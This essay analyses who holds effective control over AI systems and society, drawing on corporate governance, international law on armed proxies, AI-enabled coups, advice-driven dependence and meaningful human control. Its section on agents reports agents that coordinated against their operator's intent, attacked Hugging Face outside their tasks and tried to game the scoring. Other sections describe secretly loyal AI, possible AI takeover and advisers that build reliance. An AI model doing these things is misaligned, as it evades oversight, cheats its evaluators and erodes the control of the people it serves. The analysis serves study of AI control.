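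*Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes two ways the founders' control can lapse. Their special share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the founders' company for 90 days. If most of them can't agree on how to vote the share, its votes split in the same proportions as the public's. The founders would then still own 50.1% of the vote, but the public shareholders would decide the result. The trust's share has no expiry date. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* cites a Reuters report that directors will serve staggered three-year terms after the founders' share is gone, which makes it slower for shareholders to replace the directors they elect.

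### Testing who decides

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that handing decisions to AI doesn't by itself disempower people. People may keep effective decision rights, the option of replacing the AI, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. These suggest three tests of who has effective control: whose decision stands when people and the AI disagree, who can dismiss the other, and who can change the rules.

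Disagreements give the most direct evidence of who has effective control, because they rule out cases like Dahl's chameleon senator, who is on the winning side only because he backs whatever he expects to pass. OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. Stokel-Walker recounts that Altman returned four days later, after a staff revolt and pressure from investors, while most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. The board had the legal right to dismiss him but could not make the dismissal last.

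But a single disagreement shows only who won on one matter, on one occasion. OpenAI's staff might not have revolted for a less popular chief executive. People who expect to lose also often don't object, so the strongest party may never face open disagreement. The president in Case 1 could test her control by refusing a few recommendations at random and seeing whether her ministries obeyed. Refusing good advice would do harm, though, and if she limited the harm by keeping to trivial matters, she would learn only who controls those, and an AI that wanted to keep its position could give way on them.

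The power to dismiss works even without open disagreement, because people who can lose their jobs have a reason to anticipate what their superior wants. By this test, the dictator in Case 2 controls his AIs if he can replace any of them and they can't replace him. A right of dismissal that nobody uses can look like a formality but still be effective. In 1975 Australia's governor-general, John Kerr, dismissed the elected prime minister, Gough Whitlam. The dismissal stood, and Whitlam lost the election that followed.

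This test misleads when the person with the right to dismiss has no real alternative. If every AI system that could run the president's ministries would give much the same advice, replacing one with another would change little. The people who can dismiss may also be among those they can dismiss. OpenAI's foundation can now remove every director of the commercial company, but Stokel-Walker notes that many of the foundation's own directors also sit on the commercial board, so in some disputes they would have to dismiss themselves. The power to dismiss also doesn't include the power to change individual decisions. Anthropic's trust can replace four directors, but a trustee can't use that power to rewrite a particular product decision.

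The power to change the rules should count for most in the long run, since whoever has it can change who wins disagreements and who can dismiss whom. It is also the hardest power to find out about. Before the public offering, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, found no clause in Anthropic's charter that let other shareholders override the trust, and concluded that any such mechanism had to be in the trust's own agreement, which is not public. After the October filing, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the new arrangements as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees joined them. He expects the trust to run the company once enough founders have left. If he is right, the trust has the stronger position in ordinary times, but the founders could overrule it in a crisis with the employees' help.

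A right to change the rules can also be so widely shared that no one can use it. If an amendment requires the consent of five separate groups, each may be able to block it, but none can pass it alone. An amendment also takes effect only if the people or systems that apply the rules follow it. In Case 4, the citizens' vote gives them control if the AIs would obey an amendment that the AIs disliked. If the AIs also count the votes and interpret the wording, the citizens' right to amend the charter might give them no more control than the president's right to refuse gives the president.

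## Attributing control when people act through AI agents

When a delegate decides most matters without waiting for orders, the principal's right to give them does little to show who is in control. A ruler with a million AI officials can't approve every arrest, and a company that launches thousands of AI agents doesn't choose each of their steps. International courts have faced this question of control for decades, because states often fight through armed groups that they pay and supply but don't formally command, and two courts have given different answers.

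### Armed groups and their sponsors

In the early 1980s the United States backed the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government. Nicaragua sued at the International Court of Justice, partly over kidnappings and killings by the contras. ICJ (1986) held that financing, training and equipping the rebels did not make the United States responsible for those acts. Even choosing their targets and planning their whole campaign would not have been enough. Nicaragua had to show that the United States had "effective control" of the particular operations in which the abuses happened. Effective control in this sense means directing a specific operation, so it is narrower than de facto power in general.

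The judges reasoned that a force could depend heavily on its sponsor and still commit such acts on its own. Their evidence included a manual on psychological warfare that the CIA supplied in 1983. Edgar Chamorro, a former contra leader, testified that he replaced the pages containing two of its worst passages in about 2,000 copies. He also described commanders who preferred to win civilians' loyalty by frightening them, whatever the manual recommended. A congressional committee found that hardly anyone at the CIA except the manual's author had paid it much attention, and that most agency officials learned of it from the news.

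Judges at the United Nations tribunal for war crimes in the former Yugoslavia rejected this standard for organised forces in the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb. Some of the charges applied only to an international war, so the judges had to decide whether the Bosnian Serb army had been acting for Yugoslavia. They ruled on appeal that a state needs only "overall control" of an organised armed group (ICTY 1999). The state must do more than pay and equip the group, such as helping to plan its military activity, but it needn't order particular operations. The judges still required specific instructions from the state, or its public approval afterwards, for acts by lone individuals and unorganised groups.

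The two standards led to opposite verdicts on the same facts. After Yugoslavia officially withdrew its army from Bosnia in May 1992, many of its officers kept equivalent posts in the Bosnian Serb force, and Yugoslavia kept paying them. The trial judges applied the Nicaragua standard and found too little control. The appeal judges accepted the same facts, applied their own standard and found that Yugoslavia had controlled the force. Under the Tadić standard, the United States would probably also have been found to control the contras if it had planned their whole campaign. But the tribunal required stronger evidence when a sponsor acts outside its own territory, and thought control was easier to establish when the sponsor is a neighbour trying to gain land.

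The tribunal had good reason to use the looser standard, because a state could otherwise escape blame by not putting its orders into words. States already answer for their own soldiers even when the soldiers disobey. In a 1926 case the tribunal cites, a claims commission held Mexico responsible after soldiers with orders to protect a group of Americans joined in killing them.

This reasoning works for assigning blame, but it also shows why responsibility is a poor guide to control. Mexico was held responsible for an outcome that the highest local official had ordered the soldiers to prevent. To classify futures by who controls them, we need to know whether the principal could have brought about a different outcome by choosing it.

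### Obedient AIs and disobedient ones

Suppose the dictator in Case 2 tells his police systems to prevent unrest, and they arrest a teacher he has never heard of. He doesn't control the arrest under the Nicaragua standard, because he gave no instruction about it, but he does under the Tadić standard, because he equips the police systems and sets their general plans.

Whether the dictator controls the arrest of teachers depends on whether an order to leave them alone would have worked. In Case 2 it would have, because his systems have no purposes of their own. The contras did have their own purposes, which is why the judges in the Nicaragua case hesitated to treat their acts as American. The dictator therefore controls the policy on arrests, and any single arrest that he hears about in time. But if the systems make a million decisions a day and he looks at 100, the other 99.99% depend on how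 well the systems work out what he would want. Theorists of meaningful human control call this relation "tracking".

OpenAI had similar formal authority over its agents in July 2026, but much less control. It had launched tens of thousands of them on a test of hacking skill, and some of the tasks turned out to be impossible. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had started exchanging messages, although OpenAI meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. Agents joined in although they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, and their main motive seems to have been to learn how the scoring worked so that they could cheat. One agent acted as a coordinator and handed out roughly a tenth of all the assignments while it was active.

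These counts are approximate. The investigators, two from the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research, delegated much of the analysis of about 1,300 very long transcripts to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI didn't know that its agents were attacking Hugging Face. OpenAI says in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that the model mainly behind the incident was an internal prototype it never intended to release.

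OpenAI resembles a sponsor with overall control in some respects, since it built the agents, paid for their computing and set their tasks. But it didn't help plan the attack, and the agents created their own organisation. OpenAI had no effective control of the operation in the Nicaragua sense, because it neither directed the attack nor knew about it.

OpenAI could presumably have ended the agents' runs if it had noticed in time. The attack wound down after many runs ended on 12 July, although Wijk and colleagues couldn't establish why they ended. OpenAI therefore still controlled whether the agents ran, but for several days it didn't control what they did while running. In Chin and colleagues' terms, its control loop failed at the sensing stage.

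The agents weren't fully in control either. Together they could do things that none could have done alone, but Wijk and colleagues believe that much of their joint effort went into trying to get around a check that OpenAI had never put in place.

### Loyalty to someone else

*AI-enabled coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) describes several ways a small group might use AI to seize a country. The leader might have AI systems loyal only to him, the systems might have a secret loyalty, or the group might have exclusive access to the strongest AI.

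In the podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson explains that a coup currently needs the cooperation of many people, any of whom can refuse. He mentions a military government in Ghana that gave back power because so much of society was dissatisfied with it. American soldiers are strongly loyal to the constitution and expect their colleagues to be as well, so a president who wanted to rule illegally could expect little help from them. If robots replaced the soldiers, current law might allow the government to program the robots simply to obey the president.

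Loyalty to one leader is the easiest of these cases to classify. If the systems are really loyal, the leader controls them, and he also controls the country if they are strong enough to overcome everybody else. Case 2 shows this situation after the coup has succeeded. The leader's formal authority need not change, because his new power comes from being able to exceed its limits without anyone in the chain of command refusing.

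When a group has exclusive access to AI systems, the systems may have no unusual loyalties. They serve whoever is using them, and the group gains its advantage by denying rivals anything as good. The group controls its systems from the start, but whether it controls the country depends on how its opponents respond. Davidson points out that heads of state who try to remove the checks on their power usually face a long struggle, and that in Venezuela the eventual autocrat spent time in prison before he won election. Better strategic advice might have shortened that struggle. The group also has less control if a company supplies the AI and can cut it off, although the company could only block the coup, not choose who governs.

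A secretly loyal system appears to serve one principal while serving another. Suppose a government buys an automated army from a company whose chief executive has secretly made it loyal to her. For years the army obeys the defence minister, because she has no objection to his orders. He gets his way in every disagreement with the army, can dismiss its commanders and can rewrite its rules of engagement, so he passes the three usual tests of who decides. But he doesn't control what the army would do in a coup, because it wouldn't follow his orders then. The chief executive controls that, provided the loyalty works and she can still give instructions. In the meantime, the minister controls the army only within limits that she sets and he doesn't know about.

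The Tadić standard would attribute control to the wrong party here. The government pays for the army, equips it and plans its operations, so under that standard it would have overall control of the force overthrowing it. The Nicaragua standard does better because it depends on who directed the particular operation, but an investigator would need evidence of an instruction that the person who gave it had hidden.

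The hidden principal may also need only a minority of the units, so the minister could lose the country even if most units honestly obey orders. Davidson tells Filan that a secretly loyal 10% of the armed forces could be enough if the other 90% do nothing in a constitutional crisis. He draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers mostly want to be on the winning side, so plotters capture radio stations to convince them that the coup has already succeeded.

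A leader who seizes power through AI systems might not control them. In a comment on *AI-enabled coups*, one reader argues that anyone who uses AI this way has to trust the systems and can't easily keep them under human control at the same time, so misaligned systems could take power for themselves. If the systems had that chance and still handed the country to the leader, the commenter would treat it as evidence that alignment was working. An outside observer might not be able to tell a human coup from an AI takeover until the leader gave an order that the systems had a reason to refuse.

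### Control through advice

The AI in Case 1 only gives advice, which the president is free to ignore. Some AI safety researchers have proposed making powerful systems safe in this way, by "boxing" them so that they can only answer questions. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) examines what happens when following the advice becomes a habit. For example, a driver stops checking an assistant's directions because they are usually right, and a year later she can't find the route without it.

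In Oberman's model a person's reliance, written *ε*, is the fraction of the time that they do what the adviser says. The rest of the time they act as they would have done anyway. Reliance changes each round as follows:

next *ε* = (1 − *δ*) × *ε* + *η* × (1 − *ε*)

*η* is how strongly the adviser's latest message builds dependence, for instance by flattering the person, and *δ* is the rate at which reliance fades. *ε* grows more slowly as it approaches 1 because less independent behaviour is left to replace.

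Suppose every message builds dependence at a rate of 0.1, reliance fades at a rate of 0.05, and the person starts with no reliance. After one round, reliance (*ε*) is 0.1. In the next round, a twentieth of that fades, leaving 0.095, and the message adds a tenth of the remaining 0.9, giving 0.185. Reliance reaches about 0.54 after ten rounds, then levels off towards 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.05), or about 0.67, where growth and fading balance. If the adviser stopped building dependence after round ten, reliance would take another 14 rounds to fall by half.

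Oberman measures the person's power by their guaranteed value, which is what they could secure for their original goals if the adviser sent the most damaging messages available. Suppose that in each round the person can do a hard task worth 1 to them or an easy one worth 0. On their own they would always do the hard task, so the most damaging message is a recommendation to do the easy one. They follow that advice a fraction *ε* of the time, so their guaranteed value is 1 − *ε* per round.

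| Round | Reliance | Guaranteed value per round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| 20 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Limit | 0.67 | 0.33 |

Oberman proves that more reliance never raises the guaranteed value, whatever the person's goals are. An adviser with more influence can always imitate one with less by using the extra influence to recommend what the person would have done anyway. The stronger adviser's most damaging strategy is therefore at least as damaging as the weaker one's.

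The proof requires that the adviser can recommend anything the person could have done. Oberman calls this the echo assumption and thinks it is realistic for language models, which can produce almost any text. The assumption would fail for an adviser that could give only good advice, and relying more on that adviser might raise the guarantee.

The model also assumes that people either follow advice or act as though they had never received it. A real driver might infer from a suggested turn that there was traffic ahead and choose a third route. It is an open question whether the guarantee still falls steadily for people who reason this way. In the model, reliance depends only on how much the messages encourage it, not on whether the advice was good, but real people often stop following an adviser who has misled them. Oberman calls the equation a caricature, and the paper's results are mathematical,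 so they don't show how fast real users come to depend on AI.

A kind adviser that always recommends the hard task gives the person the full value of 1 every round, but the guaranteed value is still 1 − *ε*, because the person couldn't fully resist if the advice changed. The president in Case 1 might likewise be getting everything she wants from her AI while losing the ability to get it any other way. Aghion and Tirole's principal defers because the agent knows more than she does, whereas Oberman's person defers out of habit.

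### When an adviser gains by building dependence

An adviser doesn't have to want power for this to happen. Suppose it earns approval each round, and people who rely on it approve of its answers more. It can give the most helpful answer, or a slightly less helpful one that increases reliance. In one of Oberman's examples, the less helpful answer lowers approval by 0.1 immediately and, starting from no reliance, raises reliance by 0.01. That adds 0.01 to approval in each later round, and the adviser values approval in each round at 95% of approval in the round before. The adviser's memory of the person resets at the end of each session, which returns their reliance to zero.

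An adviser that builds dependence in the first round of a 15-round session gains extra approval in the other 14. After discounting, this gain is about 0.097, less than the 0.1 of approval it gives up in the first round. A 16th round raises the gain to about 0.102, so an adviser that maximises approval would never build dependence in 15-round sessions but would in 16-round ones. If there were no resets and reliance never faded, it would build dependence for 64 rounds, until reliance reached about 0.47, and then stop because the further gain would be smaller than the approval lost.

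Oberman concludes that testing an adviser once, before release, can't guarantee safety, because the test measures a level of reliance that later conversations will change. Short sessions remove the adviser's reason to build dependence, but resetting it between sessions deletes useful memory. An enforced cap on reliance limits how far the guarantee can weaken, but it also limits good advice, and the people enforcing it may themselves depend on AI advisers.

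The guaranteed value measures how much control a person has lost, but not whether the adviser has gained it. Suppose control requires getting one's way at least 90% of the time. In the two-task example, the person controls what happens in a round when reliance is at most 0.1, and the adviser does when it is at least 0.9. Between those levels, neither has control. With growth of 0.1 and decay of 0.05, the person loses control in the second round, but the adviser never gains it because reliance never rises above 0.67.

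The adviser needs much less reliance when a change can't be undone. In Oberman's example, the world can move from a good state to a bad one but never back. Suppose a cap holds reliance at 0.1 and the adviser pushes for the bad state every round. The chance that the world is still in the good state is 90% after one round and just under 10% (0.9^22) after 22 rounds. By the 90% standard, the adviser then controls which state the world ends up in, even though the person ignores nine messages out of ten. A president would probably notice if an adviser made the same disastrous proposal 22 times, but might not notice if 22 different proposals all led to the same irreversible result.

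## Testing for meaningful human control

A person can have full authority to veto a machine's actions and still make no difference to what it does. Campaigners against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention, faced this problem early. In 2013 the British campaign group Article 36 began calling for "meaningful human control" over attacks, and many governments adopted the phrase without agreeing on what it required.

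The best-known attempt to define meaningful human control is Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). It adapts John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility and proposes two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing.

### Tracking and tracing

A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts that bear on them. Testing this means asking how the system would behave if those reasons or facts were different. Suppose a commander wants to avoid hitting children. If children were at the target, the system would have to detect them and hold fire. If the commander's reasons changed, its behaviour would have to change too. Good results alone don't prove tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but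 had learned to detect snow in the background, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be able to see that others may justifiably blame them for those effects. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but think that only the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The condition is not met, because no one person satisfies both requirements.

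Neither condition requires a human decision just before each attack. Some critics of autonomous weapons, including Peter Asaro, think such a decision is essential. Others think it is enough for commanders to follow proper targeting procedures before they launch. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that control can work at a distance, but they doubt that following procedure guarantees it. A general would have to judge, among other things, how accurate the weapon was, whether it could comply with the laws of war in that place, whether staff could switch it off at once and whether the enemy could hack it.

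Meaningful human control is a theory of responsibility, so it differs from control as the ability to choose among outcomes. For Fischer and Ravizza, a person can be responsible for an outcome without having been able to bring about a different one. For example, a learner driver who turns left for her own reasons is responsible for the turn, even if her instructor would have forced the car left had she tried to go right.

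Tracking comes closer to control because it requires the system to behave differently when the relevant reasons differ. But those reasons can belong to any human in the chain, including a designer or a legislator, and they can be bad. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack satisfies both conditions. The dictator in Case 2 also satisfies them if he understands his obedient AIs and knows that people will blame him for what the AIs do.

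### A missile battery and a car

On 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both crew members. The British inquiry found that the Patriot system had classified the jet as a radar-homing missile because of the way it was flying. The jet's identification signal had probably failed. The soldiers had about a minute to decide, and their training had concentrated on recognising threats rather than false alarms.

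The battery failed the tracking condition. Its crew wanted to destroy missiles and spare friendly aircraft, but the software responded to a flight path that both missiles and friendly aircraft might follow. Human approval didn't fix this, because most of what the soldiers knew about the target came from the same system. The tracing condition is harder to assess. The soldiers could expect to be held responsible for the launch, but nobody had prepared them for this kind of mistake. The engineers may have known how broad the classification rules were and relied on the soldiers to catch errors.

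In a similar civilian case in 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot, a system that steers and brakes but relies on the driver to supervise, hit a lorry crossing a Florida highway, and the Tesla's driver died. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven write that the car mistook the white lorry for part of the sky. The US National Transportation Safety Board later found that Tesla hadn't designed the system to detect crossing traffic. The car had sensed the driver's hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of the 37 minutes that Autopilot was on.

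Avoiding a collision is one of the most basic reasons a driver can have, and the car didn't track it on that road. Designers can sometimes fix this kind of failure without improving the car. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest giving automated cars separate lanes, and Tesla could have prevented Autopilot from running on roads with crossings. As for tracing, the company's engineers knew about the limitation, while the driver was responsible for supervising the car and apparently trusted it too much.

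In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio develop the tracking condition for automated cars by comparing it with an account of control from traffic psychology. That account separates choosing a route, choosing a manoeuvre such as overtaking, and steering from moment to moment. Someone can delegate the steering and keep control of the route, or do all the steering on a route that somebody else chose.

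### What the official texts require

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a United Nations treaty with 128 member states. The expert group's December 2025 draft (CCW GGE, 2025) contained the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The chair then moved the phrase from the part on existing humanitarian law to the part on duties specific to these weapons, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. The move mattered because a duty specific to these weapons could go beyond existing law.

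The group adopted a final text by consensus on 4 September 2026. Its chair, Robert in den Bosch, presented it the following week at a meeting transcribed automatically in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He described one requirement for control and human judgement, to ensure that users comply with the law of armed conflict, and another that people be able to understand a weapon's use and expected effects. The second requirement resembles half of the tracing condition.

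States agreed on wording about control and human judgement but not on what it meant. Russia wanted each state to decide the forms and methods of control. Turkey's delegate said, in another United Nations transcript, that the references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard and don't require constant direct control. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced through fundamental changes at the last minute. The Red Cross had proposed limits that depend less on the word "control". ICRC (2026) recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and allowing the rest to attack only objects that are military by nature.

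The treaty's members met in Geneva in November but couldn't agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban (Ziegler 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). As a result, no international body checks whether a weapon is under human control. States check their own weapons, and many have a separate treaty duty to review the legality of new ones.

US policy on autonomous weapons refers to human "judgment" rather than "control". The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service, which briefs American legislators, this means broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not manual control of it. What counts as appropriate varies with the weapon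 and the setting. Senior defence officials must review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment. These reviews are serious, but they happen inside the organisation that wants the weapons, and officials can waive them in an urgent military need.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or border control, so that people can oversee them effectively. The Act exempts military systems. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, override its output and stop it. For remote biometric identification, which includes matching faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Organisations that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the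 necessary training and authority. For most of these systems, the developer assesses its own compliance, and national authorities can investigate afterwards.

Of the three, Article 14 gives the most detail about what an overseer must be able to do. But it mainly regulates design and staffing, so a company could formally comply and still have overseers who catch almost no problems.

### How oversight fails

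Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, measured it among 27 radiologists who rated 50 breast scans with suggestions they believed came from an AI system but that the researchers had prepared. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

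| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the expert radiologists misread more than half of the scans that came with a wrong suggestion. They had unusually good reason to be suspicious, since nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong. In a hospital where only one in a hundred was wrong, radiologists would have far less reason to keep checking.

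Training doesn't seem to solve the problem either. In a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of instruction in using AI diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others. The trial was small and the patients were fictional, but the doctors had both expertise and a warning, which is roughly what Article 14 relies on.

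Overseers may also approve a system's decisions without judging them. Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* in 2024 that Israeli officers had spent about 20 seconds approving each strike on people whom an AI system called Lavender had marked as militants, mostly to check that the target was a man. One officer described himself as a rubber stamp. According to Abraham's sources, Lavender marked up to 37,000 people, and the army knew that about one in ten of the system's judgements was wrong. The army denied using an AI system to identify militants and said that its analysts examine each target independently.

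Reviewing 37,000 people for twenty seconds each would take one officer about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. At half an hour each, it would take 18,500 hours, or about nine years of full-time work. An army could assign more officers, but every extra decision adds to the hours needed for real review, while the AI makes each decision at very little expense. Competitors who review less can therefore act faster and more cheaply.

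Some decisions leave no time for review, however many people are available. In an emergency, for example, pilots normally defer to the aircraft's collision-avoidance system. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would hold the pilot responsible for checking beforehand, or having others check, that the aircraft will let her do what she ought to do. This is a sensible answer for systems that engineers can test against known dangers, but a weaker one for systems that meet situations nobody foresaw.

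The experiments suggest a practical way to test oversight by planting wrong recommendations among the real ones and counting how many the overseers stop. The president in Case 1, who signs whatever an AI recommends, could have her staff run this test, and she would not have to refuse any good advice. If she signed every planted error, her right to refuse would be having no effect. A good score would be less conclusive, because her staff can plant only the errors they know how to recognise.

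### "Human control" in November 2026

Politicians adopted similar language for AI in general in late 2026. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to accept that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails he wants in a "Manchester Compact", which he hopes to agree while Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. The first is that AI should follow people's wishes, and people should be able to notice when it malfunctions and intervene. The others cover openness about risks and incidents, checks by independent experts, and public confidence that AI is a force for good.

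The first guardrail amounts to a working control loop. Burnham also said that elected governments serving the public must shape AI's future, which is a claim about who should steer society. A working control loop doesn't guarantee this, since a company could have its systems firmly under control while no elected government had any say over them. The agreement also needs a way to tell whether its first guardrail holds. The Straits Times reports in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) that Britain's AI Security Institute had told the government that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof that they will work for more powerful systems.

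When the American and Chinese leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi Jinping called on both countries to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). He had also used the phrase at the White House in September, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). He didn't specify which humans should have control, which decisions they should control, or how anyone would know whether they did.

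The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, gave a narrower and more concrete version the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him saying that humans should always be "involved" in military decisions that AI makes, and that neither side should launch a major military operation without a human involved. Neither Xinhua's English report nor its longer Chinese one, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump"; 杨 and 王, 2026), mentions a military agreement. In the Chinese report, Trump brings up AI only as an area for more cooperation, alongside farm products and energy. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the arrangement would work.

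Involvement is the weakest of these standards. The soldiers who fired on the Tornado were involved, and so is the president in Case 1. Xi's wording is stricter, but the dictator in Case 2 could satisfy it, because he is human and his AIs obey him. Only Burnham's remark about elected governments would rule him out.

### From single systems to a civilisation

All these standards apply to individual systems, weapons or decisions. Even if every AI system in the world met them, people might still not control where the world was going. The tracing condition requires a responsible human for each system, but it can be a different human each time, and no person or group has to control what the systems do together.

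Suppose 50 competing firms can each replace their human managers with AI. Each switch earns the firm 3 units of profit but speeds up competition, which costs every firm 0.1, including the one that switched. Each firm therefore gains 2.9 by switching, whatever the others do. But if all 50 switch, each gains 3 and loses 5, so they all end up 2 worse off. Every AI manager might follow its owners' reasons faithfully, and every owner might understand the system and accept the blame for its actions. All 50 decisions would then meet both conditions, though nobody would have chosen the result. So Case 3, the race with no one in charge, could come about even with excellent human oversight in every firm.

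One could instead apply the conditions to the whole economy. It would track human reasons if its course changed when the relevant people's reasons changed, for instance because a legislature could ban the switch and enforce the ban. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow for this, since they count legislators among the people whose reasons a system can track. But people disagree about where society should go, so someone has to decide whose reasons are relevant, and the two philosophers deliberately leave that open. Tracing is even harder, because no one understands a whole civilisation well enough to foresee the effects of running it, and no one did before AI either.

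People also do not need to control every decision to control the direction. In Case 4, an official AI might refuse a building permit for a reason no human ever reviewed. That decision could fail the tracing condition even though the citizens still controlled housing policy through their power to amend the charter.

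## Measuring how much control someone has

How much control someone has depends on how reliably she gets her way and how many options she has. A ruler who gets her way 95% of the time has more control than one who gets it 91% of the time, and a ruler who can choose among ten futures has more than one who can choose between two. Comparing a reliable ruler who has few options with an unreliable one who has many requires a rule for weighing reliability against options. Mathematicians have studied the simplest case, voting, since the 1940s. More recently, AI researchers have tried to measure control over a whole environment.

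### Votes and voting power

Suppose Ann has 50 votes, Bill has 49 and Carol has 1, and a motion needs 51 to pass. Brodie (2011), in *Power in Weighted Voting Systems*, uses this famous example to show how much the distribution of power can differ from the distribution of votes.

The Banzhaf index counts the winning coalitions in which a voter is critical, meaning the coalition would lose without them. The winning coalitions are Ann and Bill (99 votes), Ann and Carol (51), and all three (100). Ann is critical in all three. Bill is critical only in his coalition with Ann, because when Carol is there too, she and Ann can win without him. Likewise, Carol is critical only in her coalition with Ann. Ann holds three of the five critical positions, so her index is 3/5, and Bill and Carol each have 1/5.

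In the Shapley-Shubik index, which Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik introduced in 1954, the voters are treated as joining a coalition one at a time. The pivotal voter is the one who brings the total up to 51.

| Order of joining | Running total | Pivotal voter |
|---|---|---|
| Ann, Bill, Carol | 50, 99, 100 | Bill |
| Ann, Carol, Bill | 50, 51, 100 | Carol |
| Bill, Ann, Carol | 49, 99, 100 | Ann |
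| Bill, Carol, Ann | 49, 50, 100 | Ann |
| Carol, Ann, Bill | 1, 51, 100 | Ann |
| Carol, Bill, Ann | 1, 50, 100 | Ann |

Ann is pivotal in four of the six orders, so her index is 2/3, and Bill and Carol have 1/6 each.

Bill has 49 times as many votes as Carol but the same power, so a share of votes, money or computing power is a poor guide to a share of control. Petróczy (2025) notes in *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* that from 1958 to 1972 Luxembourg had a vote in the Council of what is now the European Union but no influence on any result. The other five members all had even numbers of votes, and a motion needed 12, so Luxembourg's single vote could never make the difference. Anthropic's public shareholders are in the same position while the founders vote together, because the founders' index is then 100% and everyone else's is zero.

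The Banzhaf count can also be read more directly, as a change in the chance that a motion passes. If Bill and Carol each tossed a coin to decide how to vote, a motion would pass 75% of the time with Ann's support and never without it. Dahl's measure of power is the difference, which is 75 percentage points for Ann. Calculated the same way, it is 25 points each for Bill and Carol. Ann's score is below 100 because she can block any motion but needs Bill's or Carol's vote to pass one.

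Real voters don't toss coins, and a voter's measured power can depend heavily on what one assumes instead. In Petróczy's example, one shareholder has 20% of the votes and 300 small shareholders split the rest equally. The large shareholder's Banzhaf index is 99.89%, but the Shapley-Shubik index is only 24.92%. *Average Weights and Power in Weighted Voting Games* (2019) explains that the Banzhaf index treats every combination of voters as equally likely, while the Shapley-Shubik index treats every order as equally likely. When 300 people toss coins, about half of them nearly always vote yes, so the large shareholder decides the result. The Shapley-Shubik index in effect assumes that every level of support among the small shareholders, from 0% to 80% of all votes, is equally likely. The large shareholder decides the result only when that support is between 30% and 50%, which is a quarter of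 the range.

Petróczy prefers the Banzhaf index for bodies like this, citing research by Dennis Leech that found the Shapley-Shubik index tends to understate the influence of the largest members. But if all 300 small shareholders followed the same AI adviser, they would vote as a bloc of 80%, and the large shareholder would have no power.

### Information, value and goals

An agent in the world can bring about many more results than the two possible in a vote. AI researchers usually describe the agent's situation with *states*, *actions* and a *policy*. A state is a description of the world at one moment, and an action is something the agent can do in that state. Each action has some probability of leading to each possible next state. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. For a lift, the state might be which floor it is on and who is waiting, and the policy might be to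 answer the nearest call.

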